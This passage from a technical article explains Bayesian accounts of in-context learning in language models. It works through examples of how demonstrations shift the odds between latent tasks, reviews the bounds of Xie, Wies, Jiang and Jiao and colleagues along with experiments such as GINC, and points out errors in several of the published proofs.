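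*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) supports this picture with results from models given no examples. The largest GPT-3 model, pre-trained on ordinary text, beat chance by almost 13 percentage points on average across 57 tests of text understanding. This suggests that models learn many tasks from ordinary text, though not that the text divides cleanly into tasks.

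Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, explain that pre-training on such a mixture, with unlimited data, leads to the posterior-weighted average that Xie and colleagues describe. A model that reads half a list of opposites and then predicts loosely related words is penalized more on every such list than one that predicts opposites. Training therefore rewards the use of evidence about the task, even if the pre-training text contains no prompts made of demonstrations.

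### Counting the examples

Let θ* be the task the user intends and θ a rival. As in the example of opposites and related words, each independent demonstration multiplies the odds of θ* to θ by a likelihood ratio. When θ* really generates the demonstrations, each one adds D to the log odds on average, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of θ* from θ. After m demonstrations the log odds are therefore typically the log of the prior odds plus mD, which means that the odds grow in proportion to e^(mD). The user might want odds of 1/δ to 1 in favour of θ*, where δ is a small number such as 0.001. Solving for m gives

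m ≈ [log(prior odds against θ*) + log(1/δ)] / D

Suppose θ* starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and each demonstration is four times as probable under θ* as under its rival.

| Demonstrations | Odds, θ* to rival | Posterior of θ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 16 : 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 256 : 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1,024 : 1,000 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 4,096 : 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 66 : 1 | 0.985 |
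| 10 | 1,049 : 1 | 0.999 |

The two tasks are about equally probable after five examples, and after ten θ* is about 1,000 times as probable as the other task. The formula gives the same number of examples, since log 1,000 is 6.9 and m ≈ (6.9 + 6.9)/1.39, or about 10. The first five examples overcome the prior, and the next five build confidence in θ*.

The posterior hardly moves at first, climbs from 0.20 to 0.80 between the fourth and sixth examples, and then levels off. The rival's probability decays exponentially only in this last stretch, where each further example cuts it to about a quarter of its previous value. GPT-4's errors on biased addition followed a similar curve, although other mechanisms could also produce it.

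The number of examples needed grows slowly as θ* becomes rarer, but quickly as it becomes more similar to the alternatives. If θ* started at 1 to 1,000,000, the model would need fifteen examples instead of ten, because the formula uses the logarithm of the prior odds. At the original odds, it would need twenty if each example favoured θ* only twofold, and 76 if each favoured it 1.2-fold. D is in the denominator, so halving it doubles the number of examples.

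When there are many rivals, the starting odds compare θ* with all of them together, so a thousand rivals that each start out as probable as θ* give the same odds of 1 to 1,000. But each example can count more strongly against some rivals than others. Suppose each example divides the probability of 999 rivals, relative to θ*, by 10, and that of the last rival by only 1.5. After five examples, the 999 together are about a hundredth as probable as θ*, but the last rival is still 13% as probable. After ten, the 999 together are less than a millionth as probable, and the last rival is 1.7% as probable.

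Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, prove a general version of this result. For a finite set of distinguishable tasks and enough demonstrations, the gap between the model's probability for an answer and the correct probability under θ* is at most

βe^(−αm) + ε

The rate α depends on which rival task is hardest to distinguish from the true one. The prior affects only β, which does not depend on the number of demonstrations. The last term, ε, is how far the real model departs from the ideal predictor, and more demonstrations do not necessarily reduce it. The theorem shows that suitable constants exist but does not give their values, so it describes the shape of the curve but not how many examples are needed.

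The rate α is above zero because, in a finite set of distinguishable tasks, even the closest alternative to θ* is some distance away. If tasks form a continuous family, like the slopes in Lin and Lee's model, alternatives can be arbitrarily close to θ*, and error may follow a power law instead.

### Luck, and a bound that ignores the nearest rival

D is an average, so the formula gives only a typical number of demonstrations, and a guarantee requires considerably more. In the earlier case of opposites and related words, opposites started at odds of 1 to 9, one answer in ten was a slip, and D was about 0.79. To reach odds of 99 to 1, the formula gives (2.2 + 4.6)/0.79, or about nine demonstrations. With nine, a prompt reaches 99 to 1 if it contains at most one slip, which is true of about 77% of prompts. With two slips, the odds are only about 5 to 1. It takes fifteen demonstrations for about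 94% of prompts to reach 99 to 1.

Another bound does not involve D. The ideal predictor assigns any sequence a probability of at least p(θ*) times its probability under θ*. Its total extra penalty over the whole sequence, compared with a predictor that knew the task from the start, is therefore at most log(1/p(θ*)). With 1,001 equally probable tasks, this bound is 6.9, however long the prompt. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a bound of the same form, in which the error is at most log(N)/τ for N tasks in the mixture and a context of length τ.

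The bound holds without a minimum distance between tasks because tasks that are hard to tell apart make nearly the same predictions, so confusing them adds little error on average. It does not limit the error on a particular query, since two tasks can agree on almost every input and still give different answers to the one the user cares about.

Neither bound lets a user calculate the number of examples for a real model, because nobody has a list of the model's latent tasks or their priors. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) calls this lack of knowledge and control a major obstacle to making in-context learning more Bayesian. It proposes training a model on groups of related datasets, so that the extra datasets in the prompt convey the prior.

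### Prompts that look unlike the training text

One objection to the odds calculation is that it assumes the mixture could have produced the prompt. Ordinary documents rarely consist of unrelated input–output pairs in a row. If pre-training provided no information about such strings, we could infer little about the ideal predictor's behaviour on prompts from its behaviour on ordinary text.

To address this, Xie and colleagues modeled text as the output of a hidden Markov model, which moves through a sequence of hidden states. Each state depends only on the one before it and produces one token. A latent task, which they call a concept, sets the probabilities of moving between states. For example, a biography might usually give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A prompt that lists people's nationalities breaks this order, because "German" is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi" instead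 of an occupation such as "physicist".

The jumps are improbable under every concept, but they may be less improbable under a wrong one, and so count as evidence against θ*. They also leave the examples dependent on one another under the pre-training distribution, so the likelihood ratios no longer multiply exactly. Xie and colleagues assume that a delimiter, such as a line break, separates the examples and is not much more likely under one concept than another. The examples are then approximately independent, with a limited error for each.

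Their condition for success compares the evidence in one example with the possible harm from one jump. For every rival θ, it requires

Σ KL_j(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up the average evidence for θ* over the tokens of the example. The right side adds up the largest errors that an unusual starting point and the delimiter can introduce. When the inequality holds, the average log-likelihood ratio for each rival settles below zero, and the rival's probability relative to θ* shrinks towards zero. In the worked case, if each example favoured θ* fourfold but each jump reduced that by a factor of two, the net gain would be twofold and the model would need twenty examples instead of ten. If each jump reduced it by a factor of four, no number of examples would be enough.

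Longer examples help because each informative token increases the left side, while the errors on the right stay fixed. Tokens in both the input and the answer count, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that examples with random labels remain useful.

Under these assumptions, Xie and colleagues prove that the model's error approaches the lowest possible value as the number of examples goes to infinity. They don't say how many examples it takes to come close. For cases where some rivals are too similar to satisfy the condition, Xie and colleagues show under further assumptions that the excess error left in the limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of each example.

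### A small artificial language

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a dataset called GINC, in which they knew every latent task. Each hidden state combines one of ten entities, such as Einstein, with one of ten properties, such as nationality, and a table assigns a token to each combination. A concept is a set of probabilities for moving from one property to another. The researchers used five equally probable concepts to generate 1,000 documents containing about 10 million tokens. Within a document, the entity tends to stay the same from one token to the next, much as a paragraph stays on the same person.

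The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs on these documents. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates a memory as it goes. Neither kind of model saw a prompt during training. The test prompts contained 0 to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. The table gives accuracy with 64 examples of 10 tokens.

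| Network | Weights (millions) | Penalty on unseen documents, 50-token vocabulary | Accuracy (%), 50-token vocabulary | Accuracy (%), 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 | 1.50 | 60.2 | 92.8 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 | 1.33 | 81.2 | 98.4 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 | 1.33 | 84.7 | 98.1 |
| LSTM | 28 | 1.35 | 95.8 | 99.2 |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because each token reveals more about the hidden state. With the smaller vocabulary, the LSTM predicted unseen documents no better than the 12-layer transformer, but it was almost 15 points more accurate on prompts. A network's average penalty on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how closely it matches the ideal predictor on unusual strings. Xie and colleagues suggest the LSTM may do well because its structure resembles a hidden Markov model.

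They then changed the training data for the 4-layer transformer with the 50-token vocabulary. After training on a single concept, its accuracy stayed at roughly 20 to 26% however many examples the prompt contained. The theory predicts this flat curve, because a model with only one task in its prior has nothing to update. After training on random sequences that contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, accuracy was about 1 to 3%, close to guessing. In-context learning therefore depends on training documents that each keep to one of several concepts, not just on exposure to many token combinations.

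Xie and colleagues tested ten sets of four examples in all 24 orders, and accuracy within a set varied by 10 to 40 points depending on the order. If the examples were independent evidence, their order wouldn't change the odds. In GINC, the jumps between examples could make even an ideal predictor depend somewhat on order, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the network's own mistakes. With 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy sometimes fell after the first few examples and then recovered. Xie and colleagues attribute the early fall to the distracting structure of the prompt.

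### A guarantee for a finite number of examples

Wies and colleagues gave the first bound for a finite number of demonstrations by adapting a standard framework, probably approximately correct learning. For a chosen tolerance ε and failure probability δ, a set of tasks is learnable in context if, given enough pre-training data and demonstrations, the model's error rate is within ε of the best possible rate with probability at least 1 − δ. The best possible rate can be above zero because even a predictor that knows the task makes mistakes when the answers are partly random.

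Their result applies to any mixture of tasks that meets the following conditions, and not only to hidden Markov models.

| Assumption about the mixture | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Within a task, the text before and after a line break is independent up to a factor c₁, where 1 means exactly independent | Examples that strongly influence one another |
| Every token has a probability above c₂ in every context | Prompts with probability zero |
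| Every task has a prior of at least c₃ | Tasks too rare to recover |
| Every two tasks differ by a minimum divergence | Rivals that examples cannot separate |
| The best answer leads the next by at least 4(1 − c₁²) in probability | Near ties between answers |

The probability floors give every string some probability under every task, so even an odd-looking prompt can be more likely under one task than another. This answers the objection about unusual prompts, at least for the ideal predictor.

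Wies and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rival's likelihood divided by that of θ* is below

exp(−(m/2) · [D − 8 log(1/(c₁c₂))])

once m is larger than 16T² log(1/δ) log²(1/c₂)/D², where T is the number of tokens in an example. The divergence D drives the decay, as in the simple derivation. The term subtracted from it allows for line breaks, dependence between examples and wrong labels. The factor of one half and the minimum m allow for unlucky demonstrations. The prior floor c₃ enters only when the proof turns this ratio into a claim about answers, and again only through its logarithm.

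These formulas are much more demanding than the worked case. The floor c₂ limits how much an example can reveal, so D can never exceed T log(1/c₂). The exponent therefore cannot be negative unless each example is longer than eight tokens, which excludes a pair like "hot → cold". For the same reason, the minimum m is always at least 16 log(1/δ), or 48 demonstrations for 95% confidence. The paper's main theorem states a weaker condition on the divergence, without the factor of eight, but its proof relies on the stricter result. The guarantee shows that the number of examples needed grows slowly with the required accuracy and confidence, but it cannot explain why a few short examples are often enough in practice.

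The condition on the leading answer can also be strict. The best answer must lead by about 8 percentage points if c₁ is 0.99, and by 76 if c₁ is 0.9. If c₁ is below about 0.87, the required lead is more than 100 points, so no task can meet the condition.

The guarantee still holds when the labels are randomly flipped, because the inputs can identify the task. Wies and colleagues add that labels should matter when they are the main difference between the tasks. For example, biased and ordinary addition use the same questions and differ only in their answers.

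Unlike Xie and colleagues, who assume a perfectly trained model, Wies and colleagues allow for a small error in every next-token probability. When the best answer is much more likely than the others, the error is too small to change which answer the model ranks first. When it is only slightly more likely, the model may choose the second-best answer instead, but this adds little to the error rate because that answer is nearly as likely to be right. To stay within a tolerance of ε, the error in each probability must be at most ε/8.

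However, this limit must hold after every string, including prompts. Real pre-training only lowers the average penalty over ordinary text, and prompts made of demonstrations are a small part of that text. In GINC, networks with nearly equal average penalties differed widely on prompts. The allowance for imperfect training is therefore narrow, and it is still unclear whether the trained network predicts well on unusual prompts. Wies and colleagues acknowledge that real pre-training data is noisier than a clean mixture of tasks.

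### Misleading instructions

An instruction is also evidence about the task, and it can suggest the wrong one. In their October 2026 paper, Tong and colleagues give the example of a speaker of Indian English who writes "please revert with the numbers", meaning "reply", to a model that has mostly seen "revert" mean "undo". They distinguish between using one instruction, either stated once or copied into every example, and writing a different instruction for each example.

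A misleading instruction that is copied counts as a single piece of evidence, however often it appears, so it acts like a worse prior. In the worked case, an instruction that made the rival a thousand times more probable would raise the number of examples needed by five. Separate misleading instructions each add evidence for the rival. If every example carried its own instruction that favoured the rival fourfold, each instruction would cancel the evidence from its example and the odds would never improve.

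Tong and colleagues tested the difference on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with three-digit addition. One prompt used the plus sign throughout. Another used "×" in every example but still gave the sums as answers. A third used "×", "/" or "−", picked at random for each example. The researchers increased the number of examples from 1 to 50 and measured how much the probability of each correct digit changed. With the consistent "×", the changes were large at first and then gradually shrank. With mixed symbols, they stayed irregular, with large spikes even after many examples. The results fit the theory, but the test used a single fixed query.

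The problem is harder when the instruction never occurred with the intended task. Such an instruction has zero probability under θ*, so Bayes' rule would rule out θ* whatever the examples showed. The floors assumed in Wies and colleagues' theorem exclude this case. Tong and colleagues instead assume that the model extends its scores smoothly from familiar instructions to unfamiliar ones, and they acknowledge that the pre-training distribution does not determine this extension. Their exponential rate for such instructions therefore depends on how the network behaves outside its training data.

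### Tasks outside the mixture

If a task's prior is exactly zero, its probability stays at zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains, since zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. More demonstrations make the ideal predictor favour whichever known task fits best, even if none fits well. In GINC, Xie and colleagues tested the 4-layer transformer on five concepts missing from its training data, and its accuracy was only about 9 to 13%.

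Real models can do better than this on unfamiliar rules, as GPT-4 did on biased addition. This may be because the relevant prior covers far more rules than anyone would list, or because a model can combine familiar parts. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might learn general operations such as copying and reordering, and apply them to new content.

Tong and colleagues analyse the case in which someone gives the model a plan that breaks a new task into known steps, and the model must identify each step from examples of that step. The error bounds for the steps add up, so the hardest step to identify sets the overall rate, and a longer plan adds chances for error.

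In their March 2026 paper, Tong and colleagues tried this on seven-digit addition with Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion weights, which they had trained further on six-digit addition. A plan built from six-digit addition, one-digit addition and multiplication by ten substantially improved accuracy. A plan whose steps still required seven-digit addition did worse than no plan, and even worse with more demonstrations. However, they had also trained the model on 500,000 samples of the successful plan, so practice may account for much of its advantage.

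## What is the ambiguity of a prompt, and why does it limit error?

A prompt is ambiguous when several tasks are still plausible after the model has read it. Theorists measure ambiguity as the total posterior probability of all tasks except one. This total limits how far an ideal predictor's answer can be from the answer it would give if it knew the task. Two papers define ambiguity differently, and their definitions give different values when the model favours the wrong task.

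### Two definitions

Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, begins with the writer. The writer has an intention θ₀ and produces a message x to express it. The message is ε-ambiguous if the posterior probability of that intention is at least 1 − ε:

P(θ₀ | x) ≥ 1 − ε

A computer program has an ε of zero because it specifies exactly one computation, even if it contains bugs. Ordinary language nearly always leaves some doubt about what is meant, but Jiang argues that ε must be small for any meaningful message, since otherwise the message would be useless for communication.

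Jiao and colleagues begin with the reader. They take the dominant task θ_x, the one with the highest posterior probability given the prompt, and define ambiguity as

A(x) = 1 − P(θ_x | x)

This equals the smallest ε that satisfies Jiang's condition if the dominant task is the one the writer intended. Otherwise, that ε is larger. The earlier example of opposites and related words shows how much larger. The writer wants opposites, but the prior for that task is only 0.1.

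| Demonstrations, all opposites | Dominant task | One minus posterior of the dominant task | One minus posterior of the intended task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | related words | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | related words | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | tie | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | opposites | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | opposites | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under Jiao and colleagues' definition, the prompt is as clear with no demonstrations as with four, even though the predictor is confident in the wrong task when it has no demonstrations. GPT-4 was similarly confident in the wrong task after one or two demonstrations of biased addition. A low A(x) means that one task is much more probable than the rest, but it may not be the task the user wants.

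The advantage of A(x) is that it depends only on the prompt. Suppose the prompt "Albert Einstein was" gives a posterior of 0.5 to naming his profession, 0.3 to his nationality and 0.2 to a trait. Then A(x) is 0.5 whatever the writer wants. Under Jiang's definition, the same prompt has an ambiguity of 0.5 when the writer wants a profession and 0.8 when the writer wants a trait.

### The zero-shot bound

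The bound compares two probabilities of an answer y. The first is p(y | x), which an ideal predictor gives after reading the prompt. The second is p(y | x, θ_x), which it would give if it also knew that the task was the dominant one. As before, the ideal predictor averages over tasks, weighted by their posteriors:

p(y | x) = Σ P(θ | x) · p(y | x, θ)

The proof then takes four steps.

1. The posteriors add up to one, so multiplying p(y | x, θ_x) by their sum leaves it unchanged: p(y | x, θ_x) = Σ P(θ | x) · p(y | x, θ_x).
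2. Subtracting this from the average gives p(y | x) − p(y | x, θ_x) = Σ P(θ | x) · [p(y | x, θ) − p(y | x, θ_x)].
3. For the dominant task the bracket is zero, so only the rival tasks contribute.
4. Each remaining bracket is the difference between two probabilities and lies between −1 and 1. The whole sum is therefore no larger in size than the rivals' total posterior, which is A(x).

The result is

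|p(y | x) − p(y | x, θ_x)| ≤ A(x)

With invented probabilities for the answer "physicist", the Einstein prompt works out as follows.

| Task | Posterior | Probability of "physicist" under the task | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Nationality | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trait | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The ideal predictor gives "physicist" a probability of 0.46, but would give it 0.9 if told that the user wanted a profession. The difference of 0.44 is just under the ambiguity of 0.5.

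The gap is close to the limit because the tasks disagree almost completely about this answer. The gap equals the ambiguity multiplied by the difference between the dominant task's probability for the answer and the rivals' average. The rivals' average for "physicist" is 0.02, so the gap is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.44. Ambiguity does no harm when the tasks agree. For example, a prompt may leave open whether the user wants British or American English, but "maison" becomes "house" in both.

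The bound limits the error in a predicted probability, which is different from the rate of wrong answers. Suppose the dominant task is the intended one and allows only one correct answer. The ideal predictor then gives that answer a probability of at least 1 − A(x). If the ambiguity is 0.4, software that samples answers according to their probabilities could be wrong up to 40% of the time, while software that always picks the most probable answer would never be wrong, because no other answer could have a probability above 0.4.

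The four steps still hold if we replace θ_x, the most probable task, with any other task, and the gap is then at most one minus that task's posterior probability. Choosing the intended task gives Jiang's version of the bound.

Jiang reaches the same result differently, using an approximation. The odds against the intended task are at most ε/(1 − ε), but he treats them as at most ε, which is accurate only when ε is small. When ε is 0.5, the odds can be 1, twice what he allows. His conclusion still holds for every ε, because his inequalities limit the gap to odds/(1 + odds), which equals one minus the posterior of the intended task. The approximation matters more in his result for several demonstrations, where he multiplies such terms together.

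### Do models average over tasks?

The proof depends on the predictor's output being a weighted average over tasks. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real models behave like this by mixing demonstrations of several tasks in one prompt. One set of prompts mixed addition problems answered in numerals with others answered in English, French or Spanish words. Another set mixed naming a country's capital, naming its continent and putting its name in capital letters. Each task had 20 demonstrations in random order, and the researchers ran 100 prompts for each of four such sets on GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B.

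In all four sets, every model gave a substantial median probability, taken over prompts, to the answers of at least two tasks. Equal numbers of demonstrations would suggest a probability of 0.25 for each of four tasks, but the actual probabilities were uneven. In the addition set, Llama-3 gave more probability to numerals and Qwen to English words. In the country set, GPT-3.5 gave much more probability to naming capitals. In a set about the letters of a word, all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter, which may be because they are less able to produce it.

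Xiong and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model, with about 86 million weights, on eight tasks, such as returning the second or the sixth character of a string. Each training prompt demonstrated a single task. When they then mixed two of the tasks in a prompt, the model's probabilities for the tasks roughly matched their shares of the demonstrations, with about one half each for an even mixture.

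This supports the averaging but not quite the Bayesian weights. If one task generated the whole prompt, a small majority of demonstrations should shift the odds sharply, as each opposite tripled them in the earlier example. Twelve demonstrations against eight should give the majority task far more than 60% of the probability. The model was never trained on mixed prompts, so there is no reason to expect it to treat them as an ideal predictor would. The proof would still hold with other weights, as long as none is negative and they add up to one. Ambiguity would then be one minus the largest weight.

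Jiang tested whether error rises with ambiguity, as the bound suggests, in an artificial language with six intentions. In the clean version, each intention used three letters of its own out of 18, so any letter revealed the intention. He also made noisier versions, including ones with ε of 0.06 and 0.11, in which a message sometimes used other intentions' letters. He trained a small transformer of about 21 million weights on each version, gave it the beginning of a message, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the true probabilities under the intention. The divergence was small for the clean version and rose slightly with ambiguity. That agrees with the bound, but the test covered only low ambiguity and measured a different quantity from the one the bound limits.

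### What raises and lowers ambiguity

Jiao and colleagues state three properties of A(x). The first is that adding text to a prompt never raises its ambiguity on average. This is because each task's posterior, averaged over everything that might come next, equals its current value. After the new text, the highest posterior is at least as high as that of the currently dominant task, so the highest posterior cannot fall on average.

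A particular piece of text can still raise ambiguity. In the table above, the first opposite raised it from 0.10 to 0.25. Before that opposite appeared, the predictor gave an opposite a probability of 0.36. Any other answer would have lowered the ambiguity to about 0.016, so the average over the two outcomes was 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.016 = 0.10, the same as before. After two demonstrations the tasks are tied, and a third demonstration lowers the ambiguity from 0.50 to 0.20 on average.

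The average is over text that the whole mixture of tasks would produce. A user who wants a rare task supplies demonstrations of that task only, so the property doesn't guarantee that the next demonstration will help. According to Jiao and colleagues, adding a particular piece of text cannot raise ambiguity if the dominant task stays the same and the new text is at least as probable under it as under every other task.

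The second property uses entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. With H(x) = −Σ P(θ | x) · log P(θ | x), the ambiguity satisfies

A(x) ≤ 1 − e^(−H(x))

No task has a posterior above 1 − A(x), so −log P(θ | x) is at least −log(1 − A(x)) for every task. Entropy is the posterior-weighted average of these values, so it is also at least −log(1 − A(x)), and rearranging gives the inequality. For the Einstein prompt, H is 1.03 and the limit is 0.64, while the actual ambiguity is 0.5. The limit equals the ambiguity when all the plausible tasks are equally likely, but it can also be much higher. If one task has a posterior of 0.9 and a million others share the remaining 0.1 equally, the limit is 0.82 and the ambiguity is only 0.1.

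The third property is wrong as stated. Jiao and colleagues claim that a larger set of possible tasks gives the same prompt a lower or equal ambiguity, because it offers more candidates for the dominant task. But ambiguity can rise as tasks are added, from 0.5 with two equally likely tasks to 0.75 with four.

The proof is wrong because it compares the highest value of P(θ | x) over the smaller and larger sets as if adding tasks left the old tasks' probabilities unchanged. If it did, the highest value could not fall, and the inequality would follow. But posteriors must add up to one within each set, so new tasks that fit the prompt lower the probabilities of the old ones. For example, if four tasks are equally probable given the prompt, each has a posterior of 0.25, but if the set contains only the first two, each has 0.5.

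Enlarging the set of tasks can raise or lower ambiguity. Ambiguity rises if the new tasks fit the prompt somewhat but none overtakes the task that was most probable before. It falls if one new task fits so well that it dominates, for example with a posterior of 0.9 where the first two tasks had been tied. The zero-shot bound doesn't rely on ambiguity falling as the set grows, so the mistake doesn't affect the bound. Correcting the mistake does remove one reason to expect short prompts to be less ambiguous for a model that has learned more tasks.

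*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the mathematics of neural networks, repeats the zero-shot proof and suggests dividing ambiguity into doubt about what the query describes and doubt about what the output should be. For example, "Jordan was" might refer to a basketball player or a country, and the user might want a profession or something else. If the player has probability 0.8, and a profession has probability 0.7 given the player, the combined reading has probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The ambiguity is then 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, slightly less than the sum of the separate doubts, 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The review offers this as an illustration, which needs the extra assumption that each task is a pair made up of a subject and a kind of output.

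### The error left over from pre-training

The bound so far describes an ideal predictor. Jiang assumes that the trained model is one, which would require unlimited data and a large enough network, and he accepts that his results don't apply to small models. Jiao and colleagues instead add terms for imperfect pre-training. Their full zero-shot theorem, with p̂ for the trained model's probability, is

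|p̂(y | x) − p(y | x, θ_x)| ≤ O(|V|^(n+2) · r / (Nn)^(1/4)) + O(r · √(log(1/δ) / (Nn))) + A(x)

Here |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, n is the maximum length of a document, N is the number of documents, and r is the length of the answer in tokens. The training data therefore contain at most Nn tokens. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and O(·) hides a constant factor.

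To derive the first term, Jiao and colleagues first show that a transformer can store the correct next-token probabilities after every possible text of up to n tokens if its layers are about |V|^(n+1) numbers wide. They then bound the difference between the average penalty on the training data and the average on all text. For a network that large, the bound grows with the number of possible texts and shrinks with the square root of the number of training tokens. Converting a penalty into an error in probability takes a second square root, which is why the theorem contains a fourth root. Finally, they use the bound on the average error to bound the largest error after any text.

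Two probabilities can't differ by more than one, so a bound above one is vacuous, meaning it gives no information. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and documents of 1,000 tokens, |V|^(n+2) is about 10^4,708. Even if the hidden constant is one and the answer is a single token, the first term falls below one only with roughly 10^18,800 training tokens. It is about 10^4,705 for GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. Even if the vocabulary had just two symbols, that much data would bring the term below one only for documents of seven symbols or fewer. The second term is tiny, about 0.00003 for a ten-token answer at 95% confidence if its constant is also one.

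The number of tokens needed is even larger when the hidden constant is included. The last step divides by b, the smallest probability of any text together with its next token, and Jiao and colleagues treat 1/b as a constant. These probabilities add up to one over all possible texts, so b is at most about 10^−4,699 here, and including 1/b raises the number of tokens needed to at least 10^37,600. The theorem assumes that every sequence has a positive probability, so b can't be made larger by counting only the small fraction of sequences that real text might use. The proof also treats the tokens within a document as independent observations, which they are not.

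Counting every possible text causes the same difficulty when someone chooses a prompt using only a few examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that a vocabulary V allows |V|^L possible prompts of length L, so a guarantee that treats them all alike can easily be vacuous.

Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. They compressed the models and based the guarantee on the number of training tokens, which is far larger than the number of documents. These bounds cover average performance on new text, but the ambiguity theorem requires a limit for the particular prompt that the user types. Networks with similar average penalties can differ widely on prompts, as they did in GINC.

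The review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues avoids the explicit rate by replacing the first two terms with a single unspecified quantity, the trained model's largest error over the prompts and answers in question. It also counts the error left when training stops short of the best possible weights, which the original theorem assumes is zero. The review notes that turning a small average penalty into a guarantee for each prompt would require knowing how probable the relevant texts are.

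In this form, the bound is modest but usable. Suppose a real model gives "physicist" a probability of 0.40, while the ideal predictor gives it 0.46. The pre-training error for this answer is 0.06 and the ambiguity is 0.5. The bound is their sum, so the model's probability can be at most 0.56 away from the 0.9 it should give if the user wants a profession. The actual difference is 0.50. Adding demonstrations to the prompt can reduce the ambiguity, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it reduces the pre-training error.

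## How much does each further example reduce the ambiguity bound?

Under Bayes' rule, each further example multiplies the odds against the intended task by a likelihood ratio. Jiang and Jiao et al. both try to express this ratio in terms of the example's own ambiguity, which is a single number for any piece of text. Jiang's bound is too low because it multiplies ambiguities as if they were odds and ignores how common each task is. Jiao et al. avoid both mistakes, but their bound is so loose that it can grow with every example while the real ambiguity falls.

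### Jiang's product rule

Jiang considers a prompt made up of an instruction, m demonstrations and a query, all written with the same intention. Each piece has its own ambiguity ε, the doubt about the intention that would remain if a reader saw only that piece. He concludes that

gap ≤ ε(instruction) · ε(example 1) · … · ε(example m) · ε(query) ≤ ε₀^(m+2)

Here the gap is the difference between the ideal predictor's probability for an answer and that answer's probability under the intended task. ε₀ is the largest ambiguity of any piece. If the instruction has an ambiguity of 0.2, two examples have 0.1 each and the query has 0.5, the product is 0.001. The simpler bound on the right is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06.

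The derivation extends the zero-shot one.

1. The ideal predictor averages over tasks, so the gap is at most the odds against the intended task, given the whole prompt.
2. These odds are a sum over the rival tasks. Each rival contributes a product with one factor for every piece of the prompt.
3. For positive numbers, a sum of products is never larger than the product of the sums. Jiang therefore replaces the odds for the whole prompt with the product of the odds for each piece.
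4. The odds for a piece with ambiguity ε are at most ε/(1 − ε). Jiang treats them as at most ε.

The replacement in step 4 made no difference to the zero-shot result, but here it enters m + 2 times. Step 3 is also wrong because the odds for each piece already include the prior odds, so the product includes them m + 2 times, while Bayes' rule includes them only once.

### Odds multiply, but ambiguities do not

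The effect of step 4 is easiest to see with two equally likely tasks, because the prior then has no influence. Suppose each example alone gives the intended task a probability of 0.6 and its rival 0.4. The odds against the intended task are 2 to 3 after one example and (2/3)^10, or 0.0173, after ten. The remaining ambiguity is 0.0173/1.0173, or about 0.017. The product rule gives 0.4^10, or about 0.0001, which is more than 160 times too low.

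| Ambiguity of each example alone | After ten examples, by the product rule | After ten examples, by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000000003 |
| 0.25 | 0.000001 | 0.000017 |
| 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.98 |

An ambiguity of 0.5 means the example fits both tasks equally well, like "sheep → sheep" when the choice is between giving the plural and repeating the word. Ten such examples don't help distinguish the tasks, but the product rule halves the ambiguity with each one. In the last row, each example fits the rival task better than the intended one, so the ideal predictor gives almost all its probability to the wrong task, yet the product rule still lowers the ambiguity.

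The extra confidence comes from how Jiang proves the rule for two messages, the case he starts with. He multiplies their posteriors as though the messages could have separate intentions. If each message gives the intended task a posterior of 0.6 and its rival 0.4, both messages have the intended task with probability 0.36, both have the rival with probability 0.16, and they have different tasks with probability 0.48. He subtracts 0.16 from one and gets 0.84 for the intended task. But the messages share one intention by assumption, so they can't have different tasks, and the 0.48 should be excluded. The correct probability is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69.

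The product rule's error is small for clear examples, with an estimate of the remaining ambiguity about 10% too low after ten examples with an ambiguity of 0.01 each. With ambiguous examples, it badly underestimates how many a prompt needs. To bring the ambiguity below 0.01 with examples that each have an ambiguity of 0.4, the product rule requires six and Bayes' rule requires twelve. The ambiguity falls exponentially under both rules, but more slowly under Bayes' rule.

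### The test with six intentions

Jiang tested the rule in his artificial language with six intentions. He had the trained model write several messages with the same intention, each 20 letters long and ending with a line break. He then joined them into one prompt and measured the divergence from the true probabilities as before. In the clean language, the divergence was small and stayed constant as he added messages. In the noisier languages, it was larger but fell with more messages.

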